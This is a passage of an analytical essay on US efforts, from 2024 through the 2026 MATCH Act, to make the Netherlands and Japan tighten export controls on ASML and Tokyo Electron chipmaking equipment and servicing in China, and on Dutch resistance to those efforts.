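The requests of 2024 concerned machines already in China. In early March the United States asked Japan to expand its curbs on chipmaking equipment. In April Estevez led a delegation to the Netherlands. Washington wanted the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before the Dutch controls took effect. He went to The Hague and Tokyo in the middle of the year to press the US requests again.

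US officials had a good technical reason to care about servicing, because scanners need regular calibration, software updates and replacement parts, and ASML holds most of the tools and knowledge for this work. Without servicing, a Chinese factory would gradually lose the precision that multiple patterning requires. Ordering a stop to servicing could therefore partly undo the stockpiling of 2023, which a ban on new sales could not do.

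ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Wall Street Journal that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what they were used for. ASML had an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relied on a similar point only months earlier. When a commenter on its rules worried that Chinese factories might secretly resell equipment to military producers, BIS replied in part that suppliers usually keep staff on site. The US government evidently decided that making the machines wear out was worth losing some information about their location and use.

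China also pressed both allies. In late March President Xi Jinping told Rutte in Beijing that artificial technological barriers would "only lead to division and confrontation". On 2 September Bloomberg reported that China had threatened to retaliate against Japan if it imposed further chip curbs. Japan had reason to take the threat seriously because it had lost Chinese supplies of rare earth metals in 2010.

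### The July threat and the Dutch answer

In July 2024 the press reported that the United States was considering applying the foreign direct product rule to allied companies, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, if their governments did not tighten controls. ASML lost $43 billion in market value in one day on news that further restrictions were possible. According to Domino Theory, several reports that summer described the threat as a way to make the Dutch regulate servicing.

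Domino Theory doubts that Washington could legally have used the rule for this purpose. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods, software and technology, and does not by itself cover the work of a Dutch engineer in a Chinese factory. The threat was still serious, because the rule could have covered the spare parts and software the engineer needed, as well as new machines.

On 6 September the Dutch government announced that, from the next day, ASML would need a Dutch licence to export the 1970i and 1980i. Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher as trade minister, said she had made the decision "for reasons of security" and cited technological advances and the geopolitical situation. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that, because the Dutch had now listed the two models, it would apply to The Hague instead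 of Washington for licences to export them. It cited the exception in BIS's October 2023 rule.

In early October 2023, ASML could have shipped a 1980i scanner from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese factory without an American or Dutch licence. From mid-November it needed an American licence, and from 7 September 2024 it needed a Dutch one instead. The switch to Dutch licensing improved the factory's chances of receiving the scanner only if Dutch officials were more willing than BIS to grant licences.

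ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact* (2024). The Dutch requirement was formally broader than the American one it replaced. BIS had required a licence only for scanners going to advanced production. The Dutch required one for exports outside the European Union generally, so sales to Chinese factories making older chips now needed approval too.

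The Dutch also made some concessions on servicing. Later in September the government clarified that exports of spare parts and software updates for the listed machines needed a licence. This fell short of the order Estevez wanted, because the government could still approve the exports and did not forbid Dutch engineers to service the machines. According to CSIS, the government had reportedly declined, before the September rule, to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for machines already in China.

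Japan added its own controls on 8 September, less than a week after the report of Chinese threats. They covered scanning electron microscopes, which inspect chips, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. The new controls did not cover servicing of machines already in China. In October the two senior members of the US House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador asking for "urgent action" on equipment sales.

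### How Washington rewarded matching controls

BIS tried a more cooperative approach in its rules of 6 September, which imposed worldwide licence requirements on several emerging technologies, including quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and gate-all-around transistor technology. The rules also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Gibson Dunn's *United States Deploys New Playbook for Plurilateral Export Controls* (2024) explains that the exception lets American companies send a listed item without an individual licence to a country that has adopted the same control on that item.

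BIS keeps the list of eligible countries outside the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations, so that it can add a country quickly. For countries outside the exception, it still presumes approval of license applications for close partners and denial for countries such as China. The benefit of matching US controls is therefore modest. A Japanese laboratory buying an American quantum component avoids paperwork, but could probably have bought it anyway.

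The new licence exception is separate from the rule that returned the 1970i and 1980i to Dutch control. Gibson Dunn presents the Dutch amendment as an example of a country qualifying for the exception, but ASML cited the 2023 de minimis rule. The exception makes it easier for allies to import American technology, whereas the de minimis rule determines whose permission ASML needs to export its own technology.

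On 2 December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed much wider jurisdiction. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) creates two new foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced chipmaking tools going anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only if it is going to companies that BIS has specially marked on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. BIS also added 140 companies to the list that day.

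Under either rule, a foreign machine can fall under US law because it contains a chip made with American tools. Almost every chip factory uses such tools, and almost every modern machine contains chips. BIS told exporters that even one chip in a listed machine was a warning sign that US law might apply, and that they had to resolve the question before shipping. It also set the de minimis threshold at zero for much of the same equipment if it contained an American chip. With these changes, BIS could in principle claim jurisdiction over almost any competitor's machine.

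The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted most allies. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose exports are largely outside the new rules. This was essentially the exemption Estevez had offered in October 2022. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. CSIS reports that US officials judged South Korea to lack equivalent controls, so the new rules applied to its chipmaking equipment.

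The text does not quite require listed countries to have matching controls. BIS says that the listed governments belong to multilateral regimes and "have the authority to control" the relevant equipment, not that they already control it. The list includes Bulgaria and Iceland, which are not major suppliers. A country left off the list can still qualify for an exemption from the first of the two rules by adopting equivalent controls. South Korea was left off even though, according to CSIS, it had the legal power to control equipment, so BIS must have considered more than authority.

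The exemption also has limits for Dutch and Japanese firms. In December BIS moved the older immersion scanners into a new category and kept requiring a licence for some shipments of them from third countries. ASML would still need a US licence to ship a 1980i to one of the specially marked Chinese companies from a warehouse outside the group of close US partners, but only a Dutch licence to ship it from the Netherlands.

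BIS made some allowance for American toolmakers, who would otherwise lose sales to the exempted firms. If a foreign product outside the licence requirement does the same job, BIS will normally review case by case an American firm's application to supply a marked company. BIS thus implicitly accepted that exempting allies could still lead to backfilling.

Both allies moved to expand their controls again within weeks. On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for more measuring and testing equipment, to take effect on 1 April. Two days later METI proposed adding 21 items to Japan's list, including more advanced chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry responded to the Japanese proposal by reserving the right to take "necessary measures".

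### Cooperation or unilateral power

Much of this record supports calling the arrangement plurilateral. Each government wrote its own list under its own law and decided its own licence applications. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* dates new controls on emerging technologies to February 2024 in France, March in Britain and June in Canada, before the American rules of September. Eleven countries qualified for at least part of the licence exception when CSIS counted them. The Dutch also had their own security reasons. In October 2020 the defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that exporting advanced chip technology raised the chance of a NATO member facing advanced weapons.

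But the argument that Washington acted unilaterally and then granted exemptions is stronger for chipmaking equipment. Washington restricted the 1970i and 1980i first and gave the Dutch a way to take over afterwards. By September 2024 the Dutch government could choose whether it or Washington would license the sale of a 1980i to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could not exempt the sale from licensing. Even the defence ministry's memo mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States. The December exemption depended on a list that BIS had written and could rewrite, and South Korea's absence from it showed that Washington could leave out a supplier country it considered out of line with its policy.

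Taking over the licence still benefited the Dutch, because they could judge a customer differently from BIS. Domino Theory interprets the September rule as an attempt to recover some autonomy under pressure. That autonomy would matter most in disputed cases, such as a factory making older chips that might later switch to advanced ones.

The United States had the least leverage over servicing, because it had no simple way to bind foreign engineers. After a year of American requests, the Netherlands had extended its controls to parts and software, but neither ally had restricted servicing work by its own people, as the United States had. In March 2025 CSIS found that both countries still controlled services only when the work was connected with weapons of mass destruction, and that neither counted advanced chipmaking as such work.

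## Pressure under the second Trump administration

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Bloomberg reported that his officials had met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts and wanted both governments to limit the maintenance work that Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers did in China. Estevez had sought similar limits in 2024. From April 2026 the larger demands came from Congress, where members of both parties backed a bill that would force the two allies to match US controls.

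### What the administration asked for

Neither ally is known to have agreed to the 2025 request. ASML was still earning money from maintenance contracts in China in June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

Later in 2025 the United States and China reached a trade truce, and each suspended some of its recent export restrictions. It is not publicly known whether the truce changed what US officials asked of the Dutch and Japanese. US officials had a reason to ask for less, since a new dispute over chipmaking equipment could have upset the truce. The administration was also letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. This weakened the administration's argument with allies, because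 Estevez had told them in 2022 that Washington was bearing costs of its own, and it is harder to ask ASML to give up Chinese sales while licensing Nvidia's.

In June 2026, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of circumventing the export restrictions, saying that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it. No evidence for the claim was public when the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington days later, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Lutnick's complaint was about compliance with existing rules, whereas the bill in Congress would create new ones. In mid-July the administration had still not taken a public position on the bill, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reprinted as *Tech* (2026).

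### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. Two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts and James Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, introduced a Senate version on 13 April.

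The House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) applies to machines and components that the United States can bring under its export law, provided China does not already make comparable ones in high volume. It lists some machines from the start, including all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The bill would therefore drop the distinction in the Dutch and American rules of 2023, which used overlay, or alignment precision, to separate newer scanners from older ones.

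The list also includes equipment for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes in a very cold wafer, and equipment for making the vertical connections between stacked chips. These entries matter more to Tokyo Electron and Lam Research than to ASML.

The bill calls for "countrywide controls" on all these machines. Governments would refuse licences to ship or service them anywhere in China, except at existing factories that foreign companies own and run.

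The October 2022 rules covered factories mainly according to what they made. A second set of controls in the House bill would also cover any factory ever owned or controlled by SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, as well as the factories of many of their partners. These factories could receive nothing subject to US jurisdiction, even for making older chips. Lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older factory and later moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

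US officials would have 60 days after enactment to list the machines and factories, and would have to begin talks with allies at once. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

If an ally missed the deadline, US officials would have to impose the controls on its exports themselves. They could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if it contained any American parts or a chip made with American tools. BIS had claimed similar powers in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

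The United States could also restrict what foreign companies did with American components. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for use in scanners. The United States could forbid ASML to put them in machines bound for China, and it would not need to claim authority over the whole machine to do so. ASML might turn to Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier of DUV light sources, but Japan would face the same deadline.

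If the ally later adopted matching controls, US officials could lift their own, but they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

### How the versions differ

The Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more weight on diplomacy than the House version. It describes a negotiated agreement, with "positive incentives", as the best route to alignment. Officials would judge each ally separately. Before acting against one, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US security. Under the House text, US controls would follow automatically unless officials could certify that all allies had complied.

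Baumgartner then offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
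| Licences for listed machines | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |

The change in the deadline matters because Japan and the Netherlands would both have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217, even though both governments had already agreed to act.

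The substitute also drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of companies whose factories count automatically, though any of their factories that make advanced chips would still count. Older immersion scanners appear to remain on the equipment list. The text refers to the BIS category for these scanners and requires officials to ignore one set of the category's technical limits, apparently the alignment test.

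The substitute suggests using General Prohibition 10 to cover work by foreign engineers. This provision of the export regulations forbids anyone to service an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that it was involved in a violation. It could apply to a scanner that a Chinese company had obtained through a front, but it is less clear how it would apply to one that ASML delivered lawfully in 2022.

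### The sponsors and the American toolmakers

Baumgartner said the bill would close gaps in export controls and protect supply chains for weapons and critical infrastructure. Ricketts argued that China had too easily got round the current rules through front companies, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic cosponsor, described the bill as a way to stand "shoulder to shoulder with our allies", but the Dutch government does not see it that way.

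American equipment makers have mixed interests. In 2022 they asked Estevez for equal limits on their foreign competitors, and both bills, as introduced, aim for a "level global playing field". But the bill would also tighten controls on American machines, so Applied Materials and Lam could lose Chinese sales. The substitute would give them some protection. It would bar officials from using the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and it would not direct officials to impose controls that allied rules did not match in practice.

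The report that Banks's office reprinted described "significant opposition in the tech industry" to the MATCH Act and two related chip bills. It did not distinguish toolmakers from companies such as Nvidia, which would have different reasons to object.

### The route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. By mid-July the managers of the Senate's annual defence bill had put it into a package of amendments with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track them. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors of other legislation often try to attach their bills to it. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

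Senate Democrats voted on 14 July against opening debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

Three conservative groups then urged House leaders to keep the chip provisions in the final text. One of them, the think tank American Compass, called the Senate's version of the MATCH Act "stronger" than the one the House committee had passed. Allies therefore could not assume they would get the 240 days in Baumgartner's substitute.

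Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill gained support in November after espionage allegations concerning Nvidia. On 3 December Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, to which the Senate had referred the MATCH Act in April. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three export-control bills to the defence package.

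Congress had not passed the package by 7 December. Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), and a vote was due later that month.

### The Dutch campaign

Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. During the visit, on 23 June, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and rely less on China. The Netherlands had attended the launch but waited until it could join alongside European partners. The European Commission also signed on 23 June.

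Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to present itself as a reliable partner and convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. This had little visible effect, and three weeks later the MATCH Act was in the Senate's package of amendments.

Sjoerdsma did not dispute the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. He told the Dutch news agency ANP that export controls work best when countries "cooperate out of conviction", and that coercion made voluntary cooperation very difficult. He also called chipmaking equipment "the core of our economy".

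Estimates of the cost to ASML vary because they measure different things. China accounted for 33 percent of the company's sales in 2025, but that figure includes machines the bill does not cover. According to the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, the machines the bill targets account for about a fifth of the revenue ASML expected in 2026. In early December the bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to disappear if the restrictions took effect.

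The Dutch tone hardened in the autumn. In mid-November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Later that month the government issued what The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) called one of its strongest warnings yet to Washington, and parliament rallied behind ASML. Members of parliament then wrote to US lawmakers, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). By 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

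Trade minister Sjoerdsma had said in November that talks with the United States were going well. On 7 December he was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington lobbying against the Match Act, Darroch (2026) reported in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," Sjoerdsma said.

### What Europe and Japan could do

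The European Union's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023, lets it respond with tariffs and limits on services or public contracts when a country uses trade measures to force a policy on a member state. A deadline followed by restrictions on ASML would arguably fit that description. But a qualified majority of member governments would first have to agree that this was coercion, and some might not want a trade conflict with the United States over a mainly Dutch problem.

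The EU could also add the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws. That could leave ASML worse off, because it would have to choose between breaking European law and risking its supply of American parts.

Japan's government appears to have said little in public about the bill, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among its primary targets alongside ASML. Japan joined Pax Silica before the Netherlands did. Tokyo was just as guarded after the January 2023 talks, so its silence does not show that it consents to the bill. It may again prefer to negotiate quietly, and may also expect the Dutch to make the case against the bill for both countries.

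### Compulsion and cooperation

Supporters of the MATCH Act can point to the record since 2022. Chinese companies stockpiled scanners while the allies prepared their rules, and the Dutch left older immersion models uncontrolled until after Washington acted. Three years of requests did not produce a ban on servicing. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) as a way to close this "allied gap". A fixed deadline would also make it harder for an ally to prolong negotiations while its companies continued selling to China.

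Critics argue that compulsion would damage the cooperation the controls depend on. Their argument is most convincing for servicing and enforcement. American officials cannot easily check what an ASML engineer does inside a factory in Wuhan without Dutch help. A Dutch government that considered the American rules illegitimate could formally comply with them but share less information.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, also says, much as Wennink did in 2023, that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in this argument, and Chinese firms already have strong reasons to build their own. The bill partly allows for their success, since US officials would review the list of machines every year, and one test for adding a machine is whether China can make a comparable one. But the House text fixes that comparison at the date of enactment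 and lists immersion scanners by name, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not automatically free ASML to compete.

Gore-Langton also warns that halting maintenance in China could stall a large part of world chip production. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands, and carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks. The bill's exception for existing foreign-owned factories would limit the damage, but it would not protect customers who buy ordinary chips from SMIC or Hua Hong, because the original House bill would also cut off those companies' older factories.
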